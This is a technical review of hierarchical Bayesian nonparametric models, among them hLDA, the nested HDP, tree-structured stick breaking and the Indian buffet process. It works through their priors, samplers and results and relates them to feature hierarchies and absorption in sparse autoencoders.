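Each level receives a fraction $V_\ell$ of what remains after the levels above it. This fraction has mean $m$ and varies less between documents when $\pi$ is larger. With $m=0.5$, the levels receive on average 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of a document's words. If $\pi=100$ also, the standard deviation of each fraction is about 0.05, so the root supplies between 40% and 60% of the words in most documents. The preprint by Blei and colleagues swaps the two symbols in a few places, but its formal definition requires $m$ to be between 0 and 1.

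The tree prior can be used with data other than words, since a topic can be any distribution that generates data. This is why the model is of interest for neural network activations.

### Why general words end up at the root

The root topic becomes general because of the paths and the level distribution together, not the tree prior alone. Every path includes the root, and the level distribution draws a large share of every document's words from it. To explain the whole collection, the root topic therefore has to give high probability to words that are useful in all documents. One level down, each topic is used only by the documents whose paths include its node, so it can give high probability to words that are common in that subset. The subsets shrink with every level, and the topics become more specialized.

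This effect is strong even in a small example. Suppose half the words in every document are "the", and the other half are "network" in computer science documents and "neuron" in biology documents. The tree has a root and two leaves, one for each field, and each document takes half its words from the root. If the root topic contains only "the" and each leaf topic contains only its field's word, every word in the collection has probability 1/2.

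Suppose the tree is inverted, with "the" in both leaves and the two subject words in the root. Both fields share the root, so it can give each subject word only half its probability. A subject word's probability then falls from 1/2 to 1/4, which makes a document with 50 subject words less likely by a factor of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Drawing more or fewer words from the root does not help, since equal shares from root and leaf are already best for the inverted tree.

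In a third arrangement, each leaf could have its own copy of "the" next to its subject word, and documents could draw all their words from the leaves and none from the root. Every word would again have probability 1/2, so this tree would fit the words no worse than the sensible one. This arrangement is closer than the first two to a problem in sparse autoencoders called feature splitting, where every latent for a name has its own copy of the direction for female names.

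In hLDA, unlike in an SAE, the priors discourage such copies. With $m=0.5$ and $\pi=100$, a 100-word document that takes no words from the root is more than $10^{18}$ times less probable than under the sensible tree. The prior on topics also discourages copies because each topic's word probabilities are learned from scratch, so the first "the" at an empty node has a probability of only one over the size of the vocabulary.

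The level distribution also partly protects against absorption. Any document that uses a child has the parent on its path, and a large $\pi$ makes the parent unlikely to contribute much less than its usual share. An SAE has no corresponding rule that a parent should fire with its child.

Topics near the root are "general" in the sense that they are useful across many documents. *Topic Grouper* (2019) describes stop words and function words as typically ending up near the root, and domain-specific words near the leaves. A word near the root, such as "the", is not a broader concept that includes a word near the leaves, such as "network". Prefix losses have a similar limitation because they sort features by explained variance, which doesn't measure how broad a concept is.

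### A parent is not a summary of its children

Ordinary hierarchical clustering merges similar data points into groups, then merges the groups until only one is left. Each internal node of the resulting tree summarizes everything below it. If the data points are documents, a node's most common words would also be common in its children.

In hLDA, a node's topic captures the words that its documents share, and its children's topics capture the words that remain. The most probable words of a parent and child are therefore usually different, whereas some earlier models of topic hierarchies assumed that parent and child topics are similar. Blei and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that the root can put all its probability on function words while its descendants put none on them.

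*Tree-Structured Stick Breaking Processes for Hierarchical Data* (2010) uses a different kind of tree for text, in which each document is assigned to one node and draws all its words from that node's topic. The paper describes its own model as a hierarchy of documents and the nCRP as a hierarchy of topics.

For neural network features, the hLDA version seems a better fit. In the earlier example, the activation for "Lily" was $u+v$, with $u$ for female names and $v$ for the name itself. A summary node would hold the average activation of all female names, which includes part of $v$ and part of every other name's vector. An hLDA-style node would hold only the shared part $u$, and a child would add $v$. The analogy is imperfect because hLDA mixes probability distributions using weights that sum to one, whereas features in an activation add up with arbitrary strengths.

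### Fitting the tree

The posterior over trees, paths and levels has no closed formula, so Blei and colleagues approximate it with a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that starts from some setting of the unknowns and repeatedly redraws each one from its distribution given the data and all the others. In the long run, it visits settings in proportion to their posterior probability. This sampler is "collapsed", meaning it averages over the topics and level distributions exactly, so it only has to store a path for each document and a level for each word.

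To redraw the level of a word $w$, the sampler multiplies two factors:

$$P(z=k \mid \text{rest}) \;\propto\; \underbrace{\frac{m\pi+N_k}{\pi+N_{\ge k}}\prod_{j<k}\frac{(1-m)\pi+N_{>j}}{\pi+N_{\ge j}}}_{\text{level}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\frac{C_{k,w}+\eta}{C_k+V\eta}}_{\text{word}}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of other words in the document at level $k$, $N_{\ge k}$ is the number at level $k$ or deeper, and $N_{>j}$ is the number deeper than level $j$. $C_{k,w}$ is the number of times $w$ is currently assigned to the path's node at level $k$, over all documents, and $C_k$ is the total number of words at that node. $V$ is the vocabulary size. The second factor is the word's frequency at the node, smoothed so that unseen words have a small positive probability.

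Suppose the word is "network", the vocabulary has 1,500 words, $\eta=1$, $m=0.5$ and $\pi=100$. The document has 100 other words, and the tree has three levels, so the last level gets the probability remaining after the first two.

| Level | Other words of the document | Level factor | "Network" at the node | Word factor | Probability of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | 50 | 0.50 | 20 of 30,000 | 0.0007 | 4% |
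| 2 | 30 | 0.27 | 150 of 8,000 | 0.016 | 45% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.23 | 40 of 500 | 0.021 | 51% |

The word will almost certainly leave the root, but it could go to either of the lower levels. Wherever it goes, it raises the frequency of "network" at that node, which makes other occurrences of the word more likely to go there too. Topics form through many such small moves.

To redraw a document's path, the sampler keeps the levels of its words fixed, removes the document from the tree and scores every path it could take. The document can follow a path to an existing leaf or start a new branch at any internal node. With four other documents arranged as in the earlier example, the three leaves and three internal nodes give the six paths in the first table. A path's score is its prior probability, shown in the table, times the probability of the document's words given the words that other documents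 have placed at the same nodes. The sampler has to draw the whole path at once because the choice at one level determines which nodes are available at the next.

The words usually affect the choice of leaf far more than the tree prior does. If a word makes up 10% of leaf A1, its first occurrence in a new leaf has a probability of 1/1,500, which is 150 times lower. The tree prior favours A1 over a new leaf under A by only 2 to 1. This fits the paper's remark that the settings for topics and levels, $\eta$, $m$ and $\pi$, influence the tree the most.

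Sampling produces a long series of trees, and there is no obvious way to average them. The usual solution is to report the sampled tree with the highest probability, as an approximation to the peak of the posterior. The sampler can get stuck near a local peak, so in the 2003 experiments Blei and colleagues restarted it 25 times from random states and kept the best run. In the later paper, the log probabilities of successive samples quickly became nearly uncorrelated, but a sampler that stays near one good tree could produce the same pattern.

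### Recovering known trees

The clearest test uses artificial documents, where the true tree is known. In 2003, Blei and colleagues generated 50 collections from each of five three-level trees. Each collection had 100 documents of 1,000 words, drawn from a 100-word vocabulary.

| Children of each second-level node | Exact tree | One leaf wrong | Two leaves wrong | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
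| 7, 6, 5 | 70% | 14% | 4% | 12% |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 48% | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| 6, 6, 6, 4 | 52% | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| 7, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 30% | 40% | 16% | 14% |
| 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 12% |

The sampler recovered the exact tree half the time on average, and no estimate was off by more than three nodes. The later paper reports better results on ten artificial collections with shorter documents, each 250 words long. Eight trees were exactly right, and one had a single document on the wrong path. The tenth tree was wrong but had a higher posterior probability than the true tree, so a better search would not have fixed the error.

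The difference between the two experiments probably comes from the topics. The later one used $\eta=0.005$, at which a typical topic puts most of its probability on one or two words, so topics rarely overlap. The 2003 experiment used $\eta=0.1$, which gives topics many more words in common. Blei and colleagues expect trees to be harder to recover when topics are similar or words have several meanings. The results are also optimistic because the documents came from the same model that the sampler was fitting.

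The 2003 paper also tested whether a CRP prior can find the right number of topics when there is no tree. On 210 collections with between 5 and 25 true topics, a single run with the prior came closer to the true number than fitting and comparing a separate model for each candidate number, and it was much faster. This supports the claim that the prior can replace setting the number of topics by hand, but only for flat topics.

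### Scientific abstracts

The best-known result is a tree that Blei and colleagues learned from 536 abstracts of the *Journal of the ACM*, a computer science journal, published between 1987 and 2004. They contain about 68,000 words, with a vocabulary of 1,539. The sampler had no information about fields, titles or authors, and it found 25 topics on three levels. The root contains function words such as "the", "of" and "and". The second level separates fields such as databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking. The third splits these fields further, for example dividing networking into verification and queueing.

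One of the abstracts is about the maximum-flow problem, which is to find the most that can flow through a network from one point to another. In the sampler state that the paper shows, more than half of the abstract's words come from the root. "Algorithm" and "time" come from the second level, and "graph", "vertex" and "flow" from the third. Individual assignments are noisier than these examples suggest. For instance, "path" is assigned to the root and "paths" to the level below.

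The same method produced 52 topics from 1,272 psychology abstracts and 56 from 12,913 abstracts of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. For the larger set, the researchers lowered the concentration parameter to keep the tree to a reasonable size.

These trees look convincing, but they are only a partial test of whether general words rise on their own. In all three, the researchers set $\eta$ to 2.0 at the root, 1.0 at the second level and 0.5 at the third, which favours broad topics at the top and narrow ones at the bottom. They also fixed $m$ at 0.5 and $\pi$ at 100, so about half the words had to come from the root.

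### Predicting new documents

Blei and colleagues tested whether the tree helps prediction by comparing hLDA with flat LDA on held-out *Journal of the ACM* abstracts. This time they left the depth unlimited, and the sampler also inferred the settings. The most probable trees had about 140 topics, compared with 25 before. LDA needs a fixed number of topics, so they ran it with various numbers around 140. hLDA gave the held-out abstracts a significantly higher probability than LDA did at every number they tried.

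The comparison suggests that the tree uses a limited number of topics more efficiently, but they do not conclude that hLDA predicts better in general. An LDA document can use any combination of topics, and they expect this flexibility to make LDA the better predictor when the number of topics is large. The comparison is also less precise than it looks, because they estimated the held-out probabilities with a harmonic mean, which a few very small values can dominate.

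In ten topics chosen at random from a 50-topic LDA model, function words such as "the" and "of" are among the most probable words in almost all of them. Flat LDA has to repeat these words in each topic because it has no shared node for them, whereas hLDA can place them once at the root.

### Are the parents the right ones?

*HyHTM* (Shahid, Anand and colleagues, 2023) used hLDA as a baseline on eight collections, including news, e-mails and product reviews. It measured how specialized a topic is by the cosine distance between the topic's word distribution and that of the whole collection; this distance is 0 when the two are identical. In seven collections, the root scored between 0.07 and 0.22 and the third level between 0.74 and 0.94. The published figures for the eighth repeat those of another model. The topics therefore also went from general to specific on new data, though a topic based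 on few documents will tend to differ from the whole collection even if it has no clear meaning.

hLDA did much worse at linking parents to children. Shahid and colleagues also measured how often the top words of a parent and child topic occur together, compared with chance. On a collection of newsgroup posts, hLDA scored 0.031 and their method scored 0.287, and hLDA also scored lower on all the other collections. Its second-level topics were about as similar to other nodes' children as to their own.

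The choice of measure could explain part of this. hLDA does not try to make parents and children similar, and a root full of generic words has no particular connection to any child. But the newsgroup tree had one root, 14 second-level topics and 107 third-level topics, so nearly nine in ten parent-child pairs did not involve the root. Words from a field and its subfield should occur together more often than chance, even if the two topics share no words. The comparison favours the new method, which uses word representations trained on Wikipedia and which the researchers tuned for the best results. Even so, low scores on all eight collections are a reason to doubt the parent-child links.

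One likely cause is that each document follows a single path through the tree. In a three-level tree, a document has only three topics to cover all its subjects. In *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, Paisley, Wang and colleagues (2012) expect this to produce nodes that blend unrelated subjects.

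## How can one data point use several branches?

Paisley and colleagues illustrate the limits of a single path with an article about an injured player. The article uses words from both sports and medicine, and neither subject is part of the other. The nCRP can put a medical topic below sports, put a sports topic below medicine, or learn a blended "sports/medicine" topic. Other documents are about only one subject, so the tree also needs a separate branch for each. Medical terms then appear in several places, and each copy is estimated from only some of the documents that use them.

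The number of copies grows quickly. Suppose there are ten subjects and a document can combine any two of them. Ten topics are enough if documents can use two branches, but if each document has one path, the tree needs ten topics at the top and at least 45 more nodes below them, one for every pair. Deeper trees would give each document more topics, but the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. nCRP trees usually stop at three levels.

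Activations have the same problem, more severely. At an L0 of 40, one of the settings that Bussmann and colleagues used, an average token has 40 active latents, and a path of three nodes could represent at most three of them. Even the sparsest Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have a target average of 10 to 20, and the densest have one of 60 to 150, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features*. A path with 40 nodes wouldn't help, because each feature would have to be a special case of the one above it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE with two built-in levels. In that SAE, the word "Bayesian" activates a top-level feature for mathematical terms such as "Jacobian" and, more weakly, another for religions, and neither feature is a special case of the other.

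### A reweighted tree for each document

Blei and colleagues suggested a variant of their model in which each word chooses a path and then a level, so a document can use several paths. But if every word followed the nCRP independently, all documents would have the same distribution over paths. The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP) of Paisley and colleagues avoids this by giving each document its own probabilities over the paths of a shared tree.

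It builds on the hierarchical Dirichlet process, which uses the Dirichlet process twice. One draw gives a global list of topics with weights. Each document then makes its own draw with that list as the base distribution, so it reuses the same topics with different weights. The nHDP does this at every node of a tree:

1. Generate a global tree with the stick-breaking version of the nCRP. Each node $i$ has a topic and a distribution $G_i$ over its children.
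2. For each document $d$, draw a local version $G_i^{(d)} \sim \mathrm{DP}(\beta G_i)$ at every node. It has the same children with different probabilities.
3. For each document and node, draw a stopping probability $U_{d,i} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$.
4. For each word, walk down from the root using the document's own probabilities. At each node below the root, stop with probability $U_{d,i}$ or continue to a child. Draw the word from the topic where the walk stops.

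The smaller the parameter $\beta$, the more closely a document keeps to one path. If a node has two children that are equally common overall, then with $\beta=10$ one child gets more than 90% of a document's probability at that node in only about 0.2% of documents. The figure is 41% with $\beta=1$ and about 90% with $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the words in a document follow the same path, and the model reduces to the nCRP.

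To get the probability of a particular node at level $\ell$, let $g_m$ be the document's probability of moving from level $m-1$ to level $m$ along the path to that node, with the root at level 0. Let $U_m$ be the stopping probability at level $m$. Then

$$P(\text{node}) = \left[\prod_{m=1}^{\ell} g_m\right]\left[U_\ell\prod_{m=1}^{\ell-1}(1-U_m)\right]$$

The first bracket is the probability of the path, and the second is the probability of stopping at its end and not before.

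Suppose each word in the article about the injured player moves from the root to sports with probability 0.6 and to medicine with probability 0.4. A word that reaches sports stops there with probability 0.3, and a word that reaches medicine stops there with probability 0.25. The tree ends one level further down, where every remaining word stops.

| Topic | Probability of the path | Probability of stopping there | Share of words |
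|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% |
| Sports, then football | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.7 × 1 | 37.8% |
| Sports, then tennis | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.7 × 1 | 4.2% |
| Medicine | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Medicine, then injuries | 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.75 × 1 | 28.5% |
| Medicine, then vaccines | 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.75 × 1 | 1.5% |

An article about vaccines would use the same medicine topic with different probabilities, so the tree needs only one copy of it.

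The extra freedom may weaken the protection against absorption that hLDA gets from a large $\pi$. Paisley and colleagues set $\gamma_1=1/3$ and $\gamma_2=2/3$ in their large experiments, which gives an average stopping probability of one third. But the stopping probability falls below 5% in about 31% of draws. A document can therefore take many words from "injuries" and almost none from "medicine", which resembles feature absorption. Larger values of $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ in the same ratio would make the parent's share vary less.

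The fitting algorithm does select a child only after its parent. It uses variational inference, which approximates the posterior by fitting a simpler distribution to it as closely as possible. For each document, the algorithm first selects a small subtree. It starts from the root and repeatedly adds whichever child of a selected node most improves the objective, stopping when the gain becomes negligible. An SAE's encoder also selects a few latents for each token, but it can select a child without its parent.

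### Does a second branch help?

Paisley and colleagues compared the nHDP with the nCRP on three collections of scientific abstracts. The table gives the average held-out log likelihood per word, where values closer to zero are better.

| Collection | Abstracts | nHDP, variational | nCRP, variational | nCRP, Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | 536 | −5.405 | −5.433 | −5.392 |
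| *Psychological Review* | 1,272 | −5.674 | −5.843 | −5.783 |
| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | 5,000 | −6.304 | −6.574 | −6.496 |

The two variational columns give the fairest comparison because they use the same kind of approximation. On the largest collection, the difference of 0.27 means the nHDP made a typical held-out word about 31% more probable. On *Psychological Review*, the increase was about 18%. The nHDP also beat the Gibbs sampler on both collections. On the *Journal of the ACM*, the Gibbs sampler did slightly better, but the difference of 0.013 is about as large as the reported uncertainty.

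Paisley and colleagues suggest that the advantage grows with collection size and document length. The larger collections also had longer abstracts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and length. It also measures only prediction, and a model can predict words well even if it places topics under the wrong parents in the tree.

After about 20 hours of fitting to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, the nHDP used roughly 12 topics per article to some degree, while a three-level nCRP would allow only three. The sports branch divided into individual sports, which seemed to divide further by team. The nHDP also predicted held-out words better than two flat topic models.

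The prior may be only partly responsible for that tree's structure. The researchers initialized the tree by clustering the word frequencies of a sample of documents, subtracting each cluster's average from its members, and clustering what was left. The starting tree therefore already had shared vocabulary near the top and more specific vocabulary below. The same procedure could be useful for activations, since subtracting the average activation for a group of female names would remove most of what those activations have in common.

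Fitting the nHDP itself to activations is harder because an activation is a single vector, whereas a document has many words that can each take a different path. One possible solution is to use Girrbach and Akata's derivation of the SAE loss, which treats the vector as a sum of many small contributions. Each contribution could then follow its own path, as a word does.

### The nested Chinese restaurant franchise

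Ahmed, Hong and Smola (2013), in *Nested Chinese Restaurant Franchise Processes*, independently developed a similar model. They describe it through counts, which makes it easier to see how a document or user borrows from everyone else. If user $u$ has passed through a node $n^u$ times and gone on to child $w$ on $n^u_w$ of those occasions, the probability of choosing $w$ next is

$$\frac{n^u_w}{n^u+\beta} + \frac{\beta}{n^u+\beta}\cdot\frac{n_w}{n+\alpha}$$

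Here $n$ and $n_w$ are the corresponding global counts. The first term reflects the user's own habits, and the second falls back on the shared tree. Stopping at a node counts as choosing a special child.

Suppose the node represents the United States, and a user has gone from there to New York six times and to California twice. Across all users, New York has 80 visits, California 60 and Texas 58. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the user's next choice is New York with probability 0.68, California with 0.26 and Texas with 0.058. A completely new region has probability 0.002. If the user creates one, it becomes available to everyone else.

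Ahmed and colleagues used the model to predict where people were when they posted on Twitter. They had about 573,000 posts from 10,000 users, with no user in both the training and test sets. Their most accurate sampler had an average error of 84 km, compared with 119 km for the best earlier method. They also removed parts of the model one at a time, using a faster approximate sampler.

| Version | Average error |
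|---|---|
| Full model | 91 km |
| No separate probabilities for each user | 98 km |
| No regional language models | 110 km |
| No hierarchy | 122 km |

In this experiment, the tree mattered much more than individual reweighting. The result may understate the value of reweighting, because the model had no earlier posts from which to learn the test users' habits. On 1,647 abstracts from NIPS, a machine learning conference, the model also predicted words better than both LDA and a topic model that allows several paths through a tree of fixed shape.

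The names "nested hierarchical Dirichlet process" and "nested Chinese restaurant franchise" can be confusing because *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes for Multi-Level Non-Parametric Admixture Modeling* (2015) uses both for a different model, in which the nesting is between levels such as entities and topics.

### A tree for continuous vectors

*Tree-Structured Stick Breaking for Hierarchical Data* (Adams, Ghahramani and Jordan, 2010) had already used a stop-or-continue rule. The probability of a node has the same product form as in the nHDP, but all data points share one set of probabilities, and each data point stops at one node, so it can't use several branches. The model's advantage for activations is the way it relates the parameters of parent and child nodes.

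If $N$ earlier data points stopped at a node and $N_{\text{below}}$ continued past it, the next one to arrive stops with probability

$$\frac{N+1}{N+N_{\text{below}}+\alpha+1}$$

With 20 points at the node, 70 below it and $\alpha=9$, the probability of stopping at the node is 21/100. A point that continues chooses a child by the Chinese restaurant rule. The value of $\alpha$ can shrink with depth, which makes stopping more likely further down the tree.

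In hLDA and the nHDP, every node draws its topic independently. Here, a child draws its parameters around those of its parent. For vectors, Adams and colleagues use

$$\theta_{\text{child}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta\,\theta_{\text{parent}},\,\Lambda), \qquad 0\le\eta<1$$

where $\Lambda$ is a covariance matrix that controls how far children can move. If the variance is $s^2$ in every direction, the prior adds a penalty of $\|\theta_{\text{child}}-\eta\,\theta_{\text{parent}}\|^2/(2s^2)$ to the loss. A child can move in any direction, including one its parent doesn't use at all, at a cost that depends only on the distance.

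The version for text is more restrictive. Each node has weights over a list of topics, and a child draws its weights from $\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\kappa\,\theta_{\text{parent}})$. With $\kappa=20$, a topic with weight 0.001 at the parent drops below $10^{-6}$ at the child about four times out of five. A topic that has nearly disappeared at one node rarely returns in that node's descendants. The Gaussian version doesn't have this problem, which is one reason the model seems better suited to continuous vectors than to word counts.

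It still matters which data points stop at the parent. Nakahara (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Methods for a Tree-Structured Stick-Breaking Process Mixture of Gaussians*, gives an update rule that sets a node's centre to a weighted average of its own data, its parent's centre and its children's centres. Take a node whose parent is at zero and whose two children are at $p+c_1$ and $p+c_2$, where $p$ is the general feature. If no data stop at the node and all the weights are equal, its centre is

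$$\frac{0+(p+c_1)+(p+c_2)}{3} \approx 0.67\,p+0.33\,(c_1+c_2)$$

This mixes the children into the parent, much as a narrow prefix does. If ten activations equal to $p$ stop at the node, the centre becomes about $0.92\,p+0.08\,(c_1+c_2)$. Tokens that have the general feature without either child therefore help recover its direction. *Inferring clonal evolution of tumors from single nucleotide somatic mutations* (2012) uses internal nodes in a similar way, assigning single-letter DNA mutations to older lineages of tumour cells as well as newer ones.

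### Images and conference papers

Adams and colleagues tested their model on 50,000 small colour images from the CIFAR-100 collection. They represented each image by 256 binary features from a deep neural network trained for image retrieval, so the experiment is a close precedent for fitting a tree to activations. The sampler ran for 4,000 iterations of about three minutes each, which took roughly 200 hours in total. The resulting tree separated images by broad colour differences near the top and by texture and shape further down. The researchers judged the tree by eye and didn't check it against the image labels.

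Nakahara fitted a version with Gaussian clusters to the same number of images in about 13 hours, after reducing each image to 256 continuous numbers. The comparison is rough because the preprocessing and computers differed. He also limited the tree to four children per node and four levels below the root, which allows at most 341 nodes.

Adams and colleagues compared their model with LDA on the text of 1,740 NIPS papers, using ten random splits into training and test papers. The best tree model beat the best LDA model on all ten splits. The advantage was clearest with few topics and disappeared with many, possibly because the link between parents and children became too restrictive. Both models did best with fewer than 50 topics.

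*Hierarchical Tree-Structured Stick-Breaking Priors* extends tree-structured stick-breaking to several distributions on one tree, as the nHDP does for the nCRP. Each draw still selects a single node, so an activation would again need many draws to use many branches.

### How much can one node describe?

A single node may describe an activation better than the number of active SAE features (the L0) suggests. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a flat mixture model with up to 32,000 regions to activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million per fit. Each region has a centre and ten directions along which its activations vary. Some regions are broad, such as one for films, and others are narrow, such as one for the word "National". Moving an activation towards a region's centre usually steered the language model's output better than an SAE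 feature did.

With more regions, Gemma's regions became mostly narrow, while Llama's remained mostly broad. The level of detail therefore depends on both the model and the number of regions, which the researchers chose. Neighbouring regions tended to have related meanings, so a tree could plausibly place several narrow regions under a broad one, though Shafran and colleagues did not fit such a tree.

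Even with a tree, a mixture model would assign each activation to one region. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) distinguishes this from adding features. Suppose two regions have centres $a$ and $b$. If an activation could belong to either, the mixture can give each a weight of one half, which produces $(a+b)/2$. An activation that contains both features is $a+b$, and the mixture needs another region to represent it. Fifteen independent features have 32,768 possible combinations, more than the number of regions in the largest mixture. This overstates the number of regions needed, because real features are not independent and the ten directions within each region absorb some of the variation. One can add the outputs of several regions after fitting, but that contradicts the model's assumption that each activation comes from only one. *Structuring Sparsity* leaves to future work a mixture of this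 kind in which several components are active at once.

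## How can overlapping features form a hierarchy?

The Indian buffet process (IBP) lets each data point have several features from an unlimited list, so unlike a mixture model, it does not need a separate region for every combination of features. Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced it in 2005 and later reviewed it in *The Indian Buffet Process* (2011). The features in the basic IBP are independent, so they form no hierarchy. Several later models add one, but "hierarchical" has at least three meanings in this literature.

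### The buffet rule

The data points are customers, and the features are dishes on an endless buffet. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, give the rule as follows. The first customer takes a random number of dishes from a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha$. If $m_k$ earlier customers took dish $k$, customer $i$ chooses as follows:

$$P(\text{take dish } k) = \frac{m_k}{i}, \qquad \text{number of new dishes} \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(\alpha/i)$$

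Suppose $\alpha=2$ and, among the first four tokens, three features are present on 3, 2 and 1 tokens respectively. The fifth token has these features with probabilities 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5, and it has 0.4 new features on average. Each choice is independent, so the token can have any combination of the three existing features, including all or none.

Every data point has $\alpha$ features on average. The second customer, for example, takes on average half of the first customer's dishes, which is $\alpha/2$, and adds $\alpha/2$ new ones. This makes $\alpha$ the prior's counterpart of L0. Since customer $i$ adds $\alpha/i$ new dishes on average, the expected number of different features among $N$ data points is

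$$\alpha H_N = \alpha\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\right)$$

With $\alpha=2$ and five tokens, we expect ten feature occurrences spread over about 4.6 different features. A two-parameter version can set the number of features per data point and the total number of different features separately.

Some papers misprint the rule. *The Infinite Hierarchical Factor Regression Model* (Rai and Daumé, 2009), for example, gives the probability as $m_k/(i-1)$. With that probability, the second customer would always take every dish the first one took, and would have $1.5\alpha$ dishes on average.

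Like the Chinese restaurant process, the IBP is exchangeable, so a Gibbs sampler can treat any data point as the last to arrive. If $m$ of the other $N-1$ data points have a feature, the prior odds that this one has it are $m$ to $N-m$. The sampler multiplies these odds by the ratio of the data point's likelihood with the feature to its likelihood without it.

### Features in order of frequency

The IBP also has a stick-breaking version, which Teh, Görür and Ghahramani derived in *Stick-breaking Construction for the Indian Buffet Process*. It gives each feature an explicit probability:

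$$\nu_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,1), \qquad \mu_k = \nu_1\nu_2\cdots\nu_k$$

Each data point has feature $k$ with probability $\mu_k$, independently of its other features. With $\alpha=2$, the expected probabilities are 2/3, 4/9, 8/27 and so on, which add up to 2.

In the Dirichlet process, the weights are the pieces broken off the stick, so they sum to one. Here the weights are the lengths that remain after each break. They always decrease, but they need not sum to one, which is why a token can have many features.

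The features are therefore ordered from most common to rarest. Prefix losses produce a similar order, but they also take a feature's strength into account. Both orders are limited because a feature's position doesn't identify its parent.

As with the Dirichlet process, one can truncate the infinite list. Teh and colleagues also propose a slice sampler, which avoids approximation by drawing a random threshold at each step and considering only features whose probability exceeds it.

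### From the IBP to a decoder

The IBP only determines which features are present. A model of activations also needs directions. The simplest choice is the linear-Gaussian model, which adds up the directions of the features present and then adds Gaussian noise. In that model, a feature has the same strength wherever it occurs. Ghahramani and colleagues describe a more flexible version that multiplies each on-off variable by a real number. In the notation used for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it is

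$$x = b + \sum_k z_k d_k + \varepsilon, \qquad z_k = s_k w_k, \qquad s_k\in\{0,1\}$$

Here $s_k$ is the switch, which has an IBP prior, $w_k$ is the strength, $d_k$ is the direction and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. This gives $z_k$ a "spike-and-slab" prior, with a spike at exactly zero and a broad distribution (the slab) over other values. Draws from this prior contain exact zeros, whereas an exponential prior yields them only at the peak of the posterior.

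Apart from the noise, this is the SAE's decoder. There is no encoder, so the fitting algorithm has to work out the switches and strengths for every data point.

*Bayesian nonparametric Principal Component Analysis* (Elvira, Chainais and Dobigeon, 2017) uses the IBP to decide which components each data point uses, as an SAE would. But it requires the directions to be orthonormal, which rules out superposition because there can be no more features than dimensions. It also gives the expected number of feature occurrences as order $\alpha N\log N$, but the correct value is $\alpha N$.

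Knowles and Ghahramani (2011), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Sparse Factor Models with Application to Gene Expression Modeling*, put the switches on the directions instead. In their model of gene activity, each hidden factor affects only some of the genes. If the model were applied to activations, each feature would use only a few neurons, but a token could have every feature at once. They fitted the model by Gibbs sampling, with extra steps that propose new factors.

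### Why independent features reward absorption

Like the L1 sparsity penalty, the IBP favours absorption, even though it counts features and ignores their strengths.

Suppose a parent feature is present on 10% of tokens, and its child is present on 20% of those and on no others. The child is then present on 2% of all tokens. With these frequencies, a flat prior treats the two features as independent, as the IBP does, while a tree prior lets the child occur only with its parent. The table gives the penalty under each prior for each state of a token, in nats, the unit for negative natural logarithms of probabilities.

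| Active latents | Flat prior | Tree prior |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Parent only | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Parent and child | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Child only | 4.0 | not allowed |

For example, the flat penalty for having both is $-\log(0.1\times0.02)\approx6.2$, and the tree penalty is $-\log(0.1\times0.2)\approx3.9$.

Let the parent be "female name" and the child "Lily", with directions $u$ and $v$ as before. An absorbing dictionary represents a "Lily" token with one latent whose direction is $u+v$, while a correct dictionary uses both latents. On every such token, the flat prior gives the absorbing dictionary's activations a log probability 2.2 nats higher than the correct dictionary's. This difference is $\log 9$, since the odds against the parent are 9 to 1, and it doesn't depend on how common the child is. For a parent present on 1% of tokens, it would be 4.6 nats.

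The comparison changes slightly when the model can adjust the frequencies. After absorption, the parent latent is active on only 8% of tokens, and the average penalty under the flat prior is 0.377 nats per token, compared with 0.423 for the correct dictionary. Over a million tokens, the absorbing dictionary's total penalty is about 46,000 nats lower. The flat prior favours the absorbing dictionary because "Lily" and "any other female name" are nearly independent, while "Lily" and "female name" are strongly correlated.

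With the tree prior, the correct dictionary has an average penalty of 0.375 nats per token. The prior excludes "child only" tokens only if "Lily" is below "female name" in the tree. A different tree could place "Lily" and "any other female name" side by side as independent features, again with a penalty of 0.377 nats. The correct tree's penalty is only about 0.002 nats per token lower, so the tree prior removes the reward for absorption but adds little penalty for it. Whether we can distinguish the two trees using the data is a question of identifiability.

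### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

The hierarchy in the hierarchical Indian buffet process is over groups of data. *Bayesian Analysis of Generalized Hierarchical Indian Buffet Processes* (James, Lee and Pandey, 2024) credits the process to a 2007 paper by Thibaux and Jordan. It uses the beta process, a random list of features with a probability for each. One beta process supplies a common list of features, and each group draws its own probabilities for them. If the groups were stories and computer code, "female name" could be common in stories and rare in code while keeping the same direction in both. The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process similarly reweights a shared tree for each document, but the features shared here form a flat list.

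The name "hierarchical beta process" can be confusing. In the model that James and colleagues analyse, the layers are levels of sharing between groups, and no feature is the parent of another. The survey *Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2024), however, describes the process as several layers of features that depend on each other.

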